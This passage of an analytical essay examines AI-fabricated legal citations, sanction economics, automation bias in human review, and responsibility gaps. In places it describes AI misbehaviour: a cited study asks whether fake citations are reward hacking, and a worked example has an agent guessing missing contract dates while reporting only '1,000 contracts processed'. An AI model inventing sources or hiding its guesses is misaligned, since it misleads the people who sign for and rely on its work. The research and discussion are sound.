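However, *AI Models No Longer Invent References* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which the newest language models almost never invented references to nonexistent works. Owen Queen and a colleague took 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between 2022 and 2025, then gave the original prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the quirks had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them.

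Both results can be true. GPT-5.1 was about a year old by the time of the Stanford report, which is a long time in this field. The tasks also differ. A request to draft a legal document pushes a model to cite authorities in every paragraph, and few of the older prompts reused in the Stanford report are likely to have done that. Developers may also have trained newer models on well-known failures, which would improve their scores on those prompts more than it would improve the briefs they write.

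Results also vary between models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of accurate references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Among models from the same developer, the smallest did worst. None of the tested models could search the web, although many lawyers' tools can. The test also required complete and accurate bibliographic details, which is a stricter standard than whether the article exists.

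Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are false.

Suppose one model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to six of the other ten. Its hallucination rate is 60%. Another model answers only 40 correctly and gives false answers to six of the other 60, so its rate is 10%, even though both models gave six false answers. The rate is useful for judging how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, but almost useless for estimating how often a lawyer who uses it will end up with a fake case. The test also covers factual questions in general rather than legal citations.

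Whether the remaining errors will disappear depends partly on their cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) considers two explanations. The first is that the model can't recall the reference and produces the most plausible substitute, in which case larger models and better search should solve the problem. The second is that training has rewarded answers that *look* well supported, in which case size alone wouldn't fix it. The study is designed to distinguish between these by comparing questions that have no correct citation with questions whose correct citation is obscure. If models invent references only because they can't recall the right one, they should respond to both kinds of question in the same way. If training rewards invention, their responses should differ, because an honest model would give no citation for the unanswerable questions.

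Together, the tests make Charlotin's explanation plausible. The best current models seem to invent references much less often than the models of 2023. But many people still use cheaper or older models, and a lawyer may not know which model a search tool uses.

### What a penalty would have to cost

Sanctions could still have contributed to the decline. The standard theory of deterrence, which Rodriguez applies to Rule 11, assumes that a lawyer weighs the effort of checking against the likely consequences of being caught. A punishment deters her if it is certain, severe and quick enough.

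Suppose that checking a brief properly costs $600 of a lawyer's time and catches every fake citation. Suppose also that an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing one, and that opponents or judges catch half of such briefs, so a lawyer who skips the check has a 2.5% chance of being caught. Money alone gives her a reason to check only if the penalty exceeds $24,000 ($600 divided by 0.025).

If a better model reduces the chance of a fake citation to 1%, her chance of being caught falls to 0.5%, and the penalty must exceed $120,000.

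Actual fines are far below this. In the 50 federal cases that Rodriguez collected, individual penalties ranged from $250 to $7,500. Under these assumptions, even the largest fine has an expected cost of $187.50 at the 5% error rate and $37.50 at 1%.

Lawyers have more to lose than the fine. Suppose that publicity costs a sanctioned lawyer $50,000 in lost clients, and that she has a one in a hundred chance of losing a practice worth $1 million. Adding a $7,500 fine brings the average cost of being caught to $67,500. The expected cost of skipping the check is then about $1,690 at the 5% error rate and about $340 at 1%, so she is better off checking at the higher rate and skipping it at the lower one.

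The risk of having to pay the other side's fees can make checking worth its cost. The largest award in Rodriguez's sample was $85,567.75, against a lawyer who had misused AI across four related cases. If our lawyer also expected an award of that size, the expected cost of not checking would rise to about $765 even at a 1% error rate, which is more than checking would cost. Most of the awards Rodriguez lists were far smaller.

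Better models therefore reduce both errors and lawyers' motive to check for them. Suppose 5% of draft briefs contain a fake citation, and lawyers check every draft and catch nine fakes out of ten. Then 0.5% of briefs reach the court with a fake citation. If better models lower the error rate to 1% and lawyers all stop checking as a result, 1% of briefs reach the court with a fake citation, twice as many as before.

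If we count only money, lawyers who stopped checking may not be wrong. At a 1% error rate, finding one fake costs $60,000 in checking. That is more than most opponents spend on dealing with one, judging by the fee awards. But those awards leave out the judge's time, the client's lost motion and the damage if the invented law ends up in a ruling.

Making checks cheaper avoids much of this dilemma. If software cut the cost from $600 to $60, the penalty would need to exceed only $2,400 at the 5% error rate and $12,000 at 1%. Hicks describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compare AI work with real court records, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. Opponents and judges can use such tools too, which raises the chance of being caught. But the tools can't yet fully replace reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs and had GPT-5 search for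 them with access to case databases. It found 84.4% of the errors but also raised many false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyer knows the risk. Someone who believes that her research tool never invents cases expects no penalty, however large the fine. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had been naive to assume in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would keep lawyers from repeating the mistake. For lawyers who don't know the risk, a sanction works mainly as a warning, so a small fine in a widely reported case might do as much good as a large one.

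### Uneven penalties

Rodriguez argues that Rule 11, as courts now apply it, has failed to deter fabricated citations. His main evidence is that the number of cases kept growing after *Mata*, and he quotes judges who drew the same conclusion. This doesn't establish failure, because lawyers' use of AI grew rapidly in the same years and there might have been many more cases without sanctions. His data also stop at the end of 2025, before the apparent decline.

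His criticism of inconsistency is better supported. More than forty of his cases ended in sanctions, but similar errors led to different results. Michael Cohen's lawyer cited three nonexistent cases and paid nothing. In *Nora v. M & A Transport*, a Louisiana federal case from 2025, a lawyer also cited three and was sanctioned. The difference came largely from the bad-faith requirement that New York's federal courts apply when a judge acts without a request from the opposing party. The federal appeals courts for the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits use an intermediate standard, requiring conduct "akin to contempt". These standards matter a great deal because judges, rather than opponents, started almost all of the proceedings in his sample.

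Sanctions also seem to have become less likely. Langham's figures show 97 monetary sanctions among the 524 US cases of 2025 (about 19%) and 58 among the 668 cases of 2026 up to July (about 9%). Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties, and the share of cases involving people without lawyers may have changed. Still, if the threat of punishment had caused the decline in cases, one would expect punishment to have become more likely.

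Rodriguez proposes four changes:

1. The committee that drafts the federal rules would spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output requires. At a minimum, the signer would confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and review the argument itself.
2. Judges who act on their own would no longer need to find bad faith or anything close to it.
3. The safe harbour would not cover AI hallucinations.
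4. Judges could award fees to the other side even if it hadn't filed a motion for sanctions.

The change on fees looks the most useful because it would raise the cost of being caught and compensate the people who caught the error. Some judges already award these fees, though Rule 11 doesn't clearly authorize them. In a 2005 survey that Rodriguez cites, 55% of federal judges thought the rule should both deter and compensate.

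Removing the safe harbour is riskier. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer who withdraws his fake cases after a private warning, pays nothing and does the same thing in his next brief, while his opponent can't recover her costs. That is a weakness, but the safe harbour also gives lawyers a strong reason to correct the record within three weeks. Without it, they might be more tempted to do what the lawyers in *Mata* did and hope nobody looks further.

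Jessica Gunder doubted Rule 11 before most of these cases existed. According to Rodriguez's summary of *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024), she pointed out that the rule excludes disputes over the exchange of evidence, imposes procedural hurdles and offers a safe harbour. She predicted that courts would sanction only people who made knowingly false statements or were deliberately indifferent to obvious facts. Because of the exclusion, the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* had to rely on her inherent power. Gunder's prediction was too pessimistic, since many courts have punished lawyers who were merely careless.

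Artigliere and Hamilton worry about the opposite error, that a harsh sanction can exceed the harm the false citation caused. A lawyer might lose clients for years over one fake case that wasted two hours of an opponent's time. Deterrence, however, requires a penalty greater than the harm, because some offenders are never caught. If courts catch half of the fakes, the penalty must be twice the harm for the expected penalty to equal it. But then the lawyer who gets caught is punished partly because others were not, which is hard to justify to somebody who made one careless mistake and admitted it at once.

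### Who gets caught

The sanctions fall mostly on small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined firm size in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. In 56% of the cases, the lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff.

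This might mean that lawyers in small firms are more likely to make these mistakes. They often have too many cases and nobody to check their work, and some can't afford full access to a research database, which was part of Schwartz's problem in *Mata*. But small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would account for a large share of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. To know whether their lawyers make these mistakes at a higher rate, we would need to know how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file.

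Small firms may also be easier to catch. A lawyer who sues a large company often faces a well-staffed defence team with time to look up every citation. A large firm has more people who might find a fake before filing, and more money to settle a dispute quietly if they don't. Pfefferkorn's study can't separate these possibilities, and Pfefferkorn doesn't claim that it can. But it suggests that the people most exposed to sanctions are often those least able to afford $600 of checking.

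Five lawyers appeared in more than one of her cases. This small number is weak evidence that a sanction usually stops a lawyer from reoffending, because the period was short and most of the cases came near the end of it. One family-court lawyer was called out in four cases within 30 days, which left little time for the first reprimand to have any effect.

Pfefferkorn excluded another 160 US cases because the people in them had no lawyer. These self-represented people outnumbered the lawyers. Bar associations can't discipline them, and they have no professional reputation to lose. Judges can still sanction them under Rule 11. In June 2023, in one of the earliest cases in Charlotin's database, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's fees. But a fine does little to deter someone who can't pay it, and a person who goes to court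 only once has no reason to follow news about sanctions.

People without lawyers also have trouble checking citations. Liu and colleagues point out that these litigants lack access to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case. They recommend better public access to court decisions, automated checking tools and plain guidance for people who represent themselves.

Comparing lawyers with these litigants, who have no licence to lose, could also help to settle whether sanctions work. If professional discipline were driving the decline, cases involving lawyers should be falling faster, whereas better models should reduce cases in both groups. Charlotin records who used the AI in each case, so a researcher could make this comparison, but the quarterly totals in Robert's article combine the two groups.

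## Can people check AI work well enough to answer for it?

A lawyer checking an AI-written brief can nearly always catch a nonexistent case by looking it up by name, but many of an AI agent's other mistakes are much harder to see. In recent experiments, doctors and programmers missed a large share of the errors in AI work and often felt confident anyway. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on practising lawyers, so the evidence about them is indirect.

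### Automation bias before AI agents

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that it causes: errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A lawyer makes the first kind if she files a brief citing a case her agent invented. She makes the second if her agent overlooks a decision that would defeat her argument and she doesn't look for it herself.

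*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't describe ordinary practice, but they show that experience gave only partial protection.

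Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, used findings like these to criticize the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that required human oversight to address the risks of government algorithms. He argued that people can't do the job these policies give them, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability for faulty software. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

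Like those policies, the full-responsibility rule relies on a person, here the adopter, to catch the software's mistakes. But Green was writing mostly about software that scores or classifies people, whereas an AI agent produces finished work. The newer experiments also show more clearly where people's checks fail.

### Doctors who already had the right answer

People who use AI often do better than people who work alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

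Those 23 reversals are only 3% of all decisions, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the system would rightly care most about the overall gain. But someone who has to answer for each mistake needs to know how often they resist the AI when it is wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physician switched to the AI's answer in 17 of them, or about 35%.

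Physicians found the AI's wrong answer harder to resist when a cited source seemed to support it. When no source did, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but the gap is very large. The physicians were also checking whether the cited sources supported the claim, as we would want a careful reviewer to do.

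Training doesn't solve the problem either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using and evaluating AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

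Someone who adopts an agent's work is probably in a worse position to check it than Chanda's physicians, who had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), making people decide first reduces over-reliance. A lawyer who asks an agent for a brief has no draft of her own to compare it with.

### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, work with a coding agent on six short tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

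In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one thing to evaluate the code beyond running the required checks. In 23 cases this step was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't see what it meant.

One task shows why a generic check can fail. The agent had to write code that kept a running total of a member's charges, and its version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. To find the defect, a programmer had to think about refunds, and then either spot the mistake in the code or enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

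In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was little help in spotting failures. Skill helped, but experience with AI agents didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people.

After participants in the study saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 28%. They chose better checks rather than checking more often. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so 39% is not a reliable estimate of how often programmers catch errors in general.

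Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a much smaller kind of review. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, and some researchers hope that people can review a few of these instead of the whole program. In the study, 86 programmers judged whether AI-written assertions were correct. They judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones accurately, so on the incorrect ones they did no better than chance. They were equally confident about both kinds. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and bad explanations made people less accurate and more confident.

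Both experiments tested how people review code, but an agent can also do things while coding that may not show up in the finished program, such as deleting a file or reading a password. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often, perhaps because the heaviest users hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

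### Time, warnings and labels

The evidence is mixed on whether giving people more time helps them check AI work. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about 7% of the time, with or without the limit. But under the limit they relied more on the AI, and when it misled them, their estimates were further from the truth.

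In Dissanayake's experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a defect takes time once a programmer has found it, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led participants to deal with the defect in the other tasks.

Warning people about AI errors can make them check some kinds of output more often but not others. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then checked its summaries more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked its maths. Some said they already trusted it with maths, and some blamed the experiment's deadlines.

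Bad experiences may do more than warnings to make people check AI work carefully. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But these are self-ratings, and nobody tested whether the students caught any errors.

The effect of a bad experience may also fade quickly. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could easily be due to chance. If the result holds up, people using an agent that is nearly always right would get very few reminders to look closely.

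Another common proposal is to label AI work, which might have helped the lawyers in *Lacey*. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer for complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign that they read more thoroughly. The study didn't measure whether they found more errors.

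### Three questions about a citation

How hard it is to check a citation depends on what the lawyer wants to know. She can search for the case to confirm that it exists, and compare the brief with the decision to confirm that the quotations are correct. To know whether the case supports the claim, she has to read the decision and understand it.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave an example of the third problem. If a lawyer asks a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case as accepting the defence on certain conditions. The lawyer then opens the case and finds no such ruling in it.

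Software can already do a good part of this work. Liu and colleagues, whose GPT-5 checker found 84.4% of the errors planted in legal briefs, also broke the results down by type of error. They compared it with Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model:

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
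| The quotation has a word or two changed | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-5 found more errors, but only about 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong, compared with 76% for Claude Code. Many false alarms involved real cases that were missing from the free database. Scores for page numbers were low because free copies of court decisions often lack the official page numbers. A tool with access to the commercial databases would probably raise fewer false alarms and score better on page numbers.

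People and software seem to have trouble detecting different errors. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, written for practising lawyers, ranks an invented but plausible quotation from a real case as the hardest error to detect, harder than citing a real case that doesn't support the claim. A person who knows the case recognises the general idea of the quotation and moves on, but software that has the text of the decision can compare the words.

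*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave fourteen AI model configurations a passage from a court opinion or brief, together with the text of the page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the claim. When Verma had swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they detected it only 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept any page that discussed the same topic. Telling them to check the cited page specifically helped, but also led them to reject more valid citations.

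A wrong page number is a fairly harmless error, but Verma uses it as a stand-in for a worse one, citing a real and relevant case that doesn't support the claim. The right answer also isn't always clear. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the study's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The models in both studies are no longer the newest, so current ones may well score higher.

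For now, a lawyer could leave the search for nonexistent cases almost entirely to software with a good database, along with most of the checking of quotations. Software can also show her where to look first when she checks whether a case supports the claim, but she still has to read the case herself.

### A thousand items and ten errors

Reading every cited source soon becomes impractical. Liu and colleagues found one brief with more than 1,000 citations, and an agent can produce that many in minutes.

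Suppose an agent lists the expiry dates of 1,000 contracts. Ten of the dates are wrong, but nobody knows it. If opening a contract and confirming its date takes three minutes, checking all of them takes 50 hours, more than a working week.

The manager who has to approve the list checks a random sample of 100 contracts instead, which takes five hours. Her sample has about a 65% chance of containing any of the ten errors, so about a third of the time she will see only correct dates and approve the list. When the sample does contain errors, it usually contains only one or two, and correcting those leaves the rest in place. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, she would need to check about 260 contracts, which would take 13 hours.

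Even if she finds no errors in a sample of 100, the list could still contain more than ten. If it contained 28, a sample of that size would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

These figures assume that she recognises every error she looks at. If she caught only 40% of them, close to the rate in Dissanayake's experiment, her chance of finding any errors in the sample would fall to about a third. In the full 50-hour check, she would find four of the ten errors.

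The sample should be random. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI model can produce a long run of correct legal analysis and then switch to fabrication, so a lawyer who checks the first few paragraphs becomes less careful before the fabrication starts. The argument rests on a highly simplified mathematical model, without data about lawyers, but checking a hundred random items takes no more work than checking the first hundred and avoids the problem.

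Software can improve on random sampling by choosing which items the manager reads. Suppose the 1,000 items are citations, the ten errors are wrong pages, and she uses the best-reasoning version of GPT-5.4 in Verma's test on court opinions. In that test, it caught about 60% of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 13% of valid citations. At those rates, it would flag about 136 items, six of them real errors. Reading all 136 would take her just under seven hours, and if she judged them correctly, she would find those six errors. The five-hour random sample finds one on average. Four errors would still remain, and she wouldn't know where they were.

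Sampling works well when the buyer can tolerate a known rate of error, as a factory can when it buys screws. The full-responsibility rule allows no such tolerance, so a person who checks 100 of 1,000 items and signs for them all also answers for any errors in the 900 she didn't see.

### What the agent leaves out

The manager would do much better if the agent told her where it had run into trouble. Suppose 40 of the contracts wouldn't open, the agent guessed their dates from an old spreadsheet, and all ten errors are among those guesses. If it reported the guesses, she could check those 40 contracts in two hours and find every error. If it reported only "1,000 contracts processed", she couldn't tell the guesses from the other dates.

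Agents' reports aren't always reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research on real coding sessions in which some failures came from a mismatch between what developers wanted and what the agent did or reported.

The manager could tell the agent to list every contract it couldn't open. That would probably help, but she couldn't tell from the report alone whether the list was complete. In agency law, a principal who didn't know the material facts usually isn't bound, but the full-responsibility rule has no such exception.

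A second AI agent could review the first one's work. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human reviewers altogether, but it concedes two weaknesses. A human reviewer who is unsure will usually say so, while a model may approve the change without comment. A reviewer from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code may also miss the same errors. The paper proposes requiring several independent agents to agree.

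AI reviews seem to give human reviewers limited help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

### A proof that nobody has to read

People can sometimes adopt an enormous piece of AI work with confidence without reading it. Suppose an AI agent returns a ten-million-line proof of a famous mathematical conjecture. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take nearly four months.

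If an AI agent's proof is written in the language Lean, a computer checks every step, so people don't have to. A fairly small program confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on how the agent found the proof or whether its account of the work is complete.

People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file matches the conjecture and that the proof uses no extra assumptions, but both take much less work than reading the proof. Lean's check is also more reliable than human reading, because it catches gaps that a tired mathematician could miss in a proof millions of lines long.

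This works because mathematicians can state exactly what the proof has to establish. A lawyer can't give a computer an exact definition of "this case supports my argument", so software that checks this has to rely on an AI model's judgment, which can be wrong. The expiry dates are somewhere in between, because a program could confirm that each date appears in the right contract, but not always that it is the date the contract expires.

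Programmers can sometimes prove that code meets a formal specification, so that people only have to review the specification. But the programmers in Kaufman's experiment reviewed short, formal statements of this kind and recognised only half of the wrong ones. An assertion that an agent wrote a minute ago also hasn't had the scrutiny that many mathematicians have given the statement of a famous conjecture. If the assertion is wrong, the computer will check the code against the wrong requirement.

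### Free not to sign

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame when checking fails a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, who may have had little control over what happened, absorbs the moral and legal blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it.

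One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but a control-room light suggested that the valve was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The manager who reads "1,000 contracts processed" has a similar problem, because the report shows that the agent did something but not whether it worked.

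A professional, unlike a crumple zone, has a choice. If she can't check the work, she can refuse to sign it, ask for more time, give the agent a smaller task or do the work herself. Nobody made the lawyer in *Brooks* file Claude's second draft unread. I think this is the right reply to the crumple zone comparison for someone who chooses her own tools and has thirty citations to look up.

It is weaker for employees. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes developers who face deadlines, competition and rising expectations, and who must preserve the productivity gains the tools promise. Careful checking can cancel those gains. An employer who bought an agent to do a week's work in an hour is unlikely to pay for 50 hours of checking, and if one manager refuses to approve the list, another may. Liu and colleagues cite several court cases in which lawyers blamed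 lack of time for not checking AI citations carefully.

An employee's freedom to refuse to sign output she hasn't checked depends a lot on what would happen to her if she refused. One test is whether she could still finish her work if she checked everything she signed. If checking the output would take 50 hours a week and she has ten, her employer has in effect decided that most of it will go unchecked, whatever its official policy.

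She could instead sign for the checks she has done, with a note such as "I checked 100 of these dates at random and found no errors." That would be honest and useful to whoever relies on the list, but under the full-responsibility rule it wouldn't reduce what she answers for. Employers and developers can also make the job easier. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were firm limits on agents, visible actions or actions that people can undo.

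The reply also depends on people knowing when they haven't checked well enough. Someone who approves a command without reading it knows this, as does a lawyer who files a draft she hasn't opened. But most of Dissanayake's programmers who handed over defective code had tested it, seen it pass and felt confident it was right, so it wouldn't have occurred to them to refuse.

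## Is anyone morally responsible for an AI error the signer could not foresee?

A person who checks an AI agent's work, finds nothing wrong and signs it in good faith may still be signing something false. Unlike someone who knows she hasn't checked the work, she has no reason to refuse. A court may be able to fine her, but that doesn't settle whether she is morally to blame. If she isn't, it's hard to see who is.

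Philosophers have argued about similar cases since 2004, mostly cases involving robots and weapons. Many of their arguments change considerably when a person approves the machine's work before it can do harm.

### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias uses the example of a candle to explain how we usually assign responsibility for the things we use. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Instructions, whether written or implied, let the user know what to expect, and so transfer control from the maker to the user.

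Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias describes lifts in tall office buildings that adapt to the traffic. One of them might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody in the building told the lift to leave him there, and the maker couldn't have predicted that it would, because it had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

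The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. Some AI systems cause harm that nobody controlled or could have foreseen.
3. The systems themselves can't be morally responsible.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for that harm.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, looked harder for someone to hold responsible. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. They also built it to make choices they couldn't predict, so Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

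Sparrow argues that blaming the commander who sent the aircraft becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own choices. The commander's position differs from that of an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells will land off target, because a shell doesn't choose its target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to bear the blame themselves.

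Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Few people would require the same for a false citation, so his conclusion doesn't apply to AI-written briefs, even if his argument for a responsibility gap does.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that several kinds of responsibility can be missing. Matthias was writing about culpability, which means deserving blame. Moral accountability is the duty to explain your reasons to other people, and a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis she doesn't understand can't fulfil it. Public accountability is the similar duty that officials owe to the public, and it is harder to enforce when a government agency relies on a private company's system. Active responsibility is the duty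 to prevent harm and promote shared goals. Engineers don't fulfil it if they think only about a system's technical benefits.

A signer can lack one of these and still have the others. For example, a lawyer may not be to blame for a false citation but still be able to explain how she checked it.

### What changes when a person signs

In the cases of the lift and the aircraft, people make their decisions first and the machine acts afterwards. A lawyer who signs an AI-written brief decides after the agent has finished. She didn't control what it wrote, but she has full control over whether the brief reaches the court. Whether there is a gap therefore depends mainly on what she knew or could have known. (A user who lets an agent file documents overnight is closer to Sparrow's commander.)

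Matthias considered this kind of approval in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, which he called the "trivial solution." He rejected it because the software was meant for places without such an expert, and he argued that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert.

Courts, journals and software projects have since adopted this trivial solution. Matthias's objection fails for a brief with thirty citations, because looking them up takes an afternoon, much less time than writing the brief. It is stronger for a list of 1,000 contract dates that takes 50 hours to check, which is a good example of Matthias's claim that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons as well as in principle.

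Sparrow accepted that having a human approve every attack would avoid his problem for a while, but he expected armies to abandon this as combat got faster. He also described a fighter pilot whose computer labels other aircraft as friends or enemies, and asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing if the label is wrong. The manager who approves a contract list because the agent reported "1,000 contracts processed" is in a similar position, but she has more than a few seconds to decide.

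*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) offers a plausible answer to a question like Sparrow's. A soldier far from the battlefield orders a drone to fire after it reports that it has found a terror suspect. The drone has found the wrong man because of a manufacturing defect. Most people would probably think the soldier less responsible than if he had shot the man with a pistol, but still somewhat responsible.

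### Three lawyers

Suppose three lawyers, Ann, Beth and Clare, each have an AI agent write a brief with thirty citations, and each brief contains one bad citation.

Ann skims her brief and files it. One of the cases doesn't exist.

Beth looks up and reads all thirty cases. They are all real. One seems to support her argument, but a qualification many pages later means that it doesn't, and Beth misses the qualification even though she is careful.

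Clare reads her cases just as carefully and misses nothing. An AI invented one of them, but the commercial database she uses contains its full text, as happened with the invented case from *Mata*. She reads it and it supports her argument.

It's very hard to argue that no one is responsible in Ann's case. She controlled the filing and should have known that AI can invent cases. She couldn't have predicted which case the agent would invent, but she didn't need to, because she could have found it in a few minutes by looking up every case in the filing.

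Beth's case depends on how much we expect of a careful reader. The qualification was in front of her, so in one sense she could have known. But competent people often miss such things, as the programmers in the coding-agent experiment did. Beth was somewhat negligent if most careful lawyers would have noticed the qualification; otherwise, she did what we can reasonably ask. We would ask the same question if a junior colleague had written the brief, so the AI makes little difference here.

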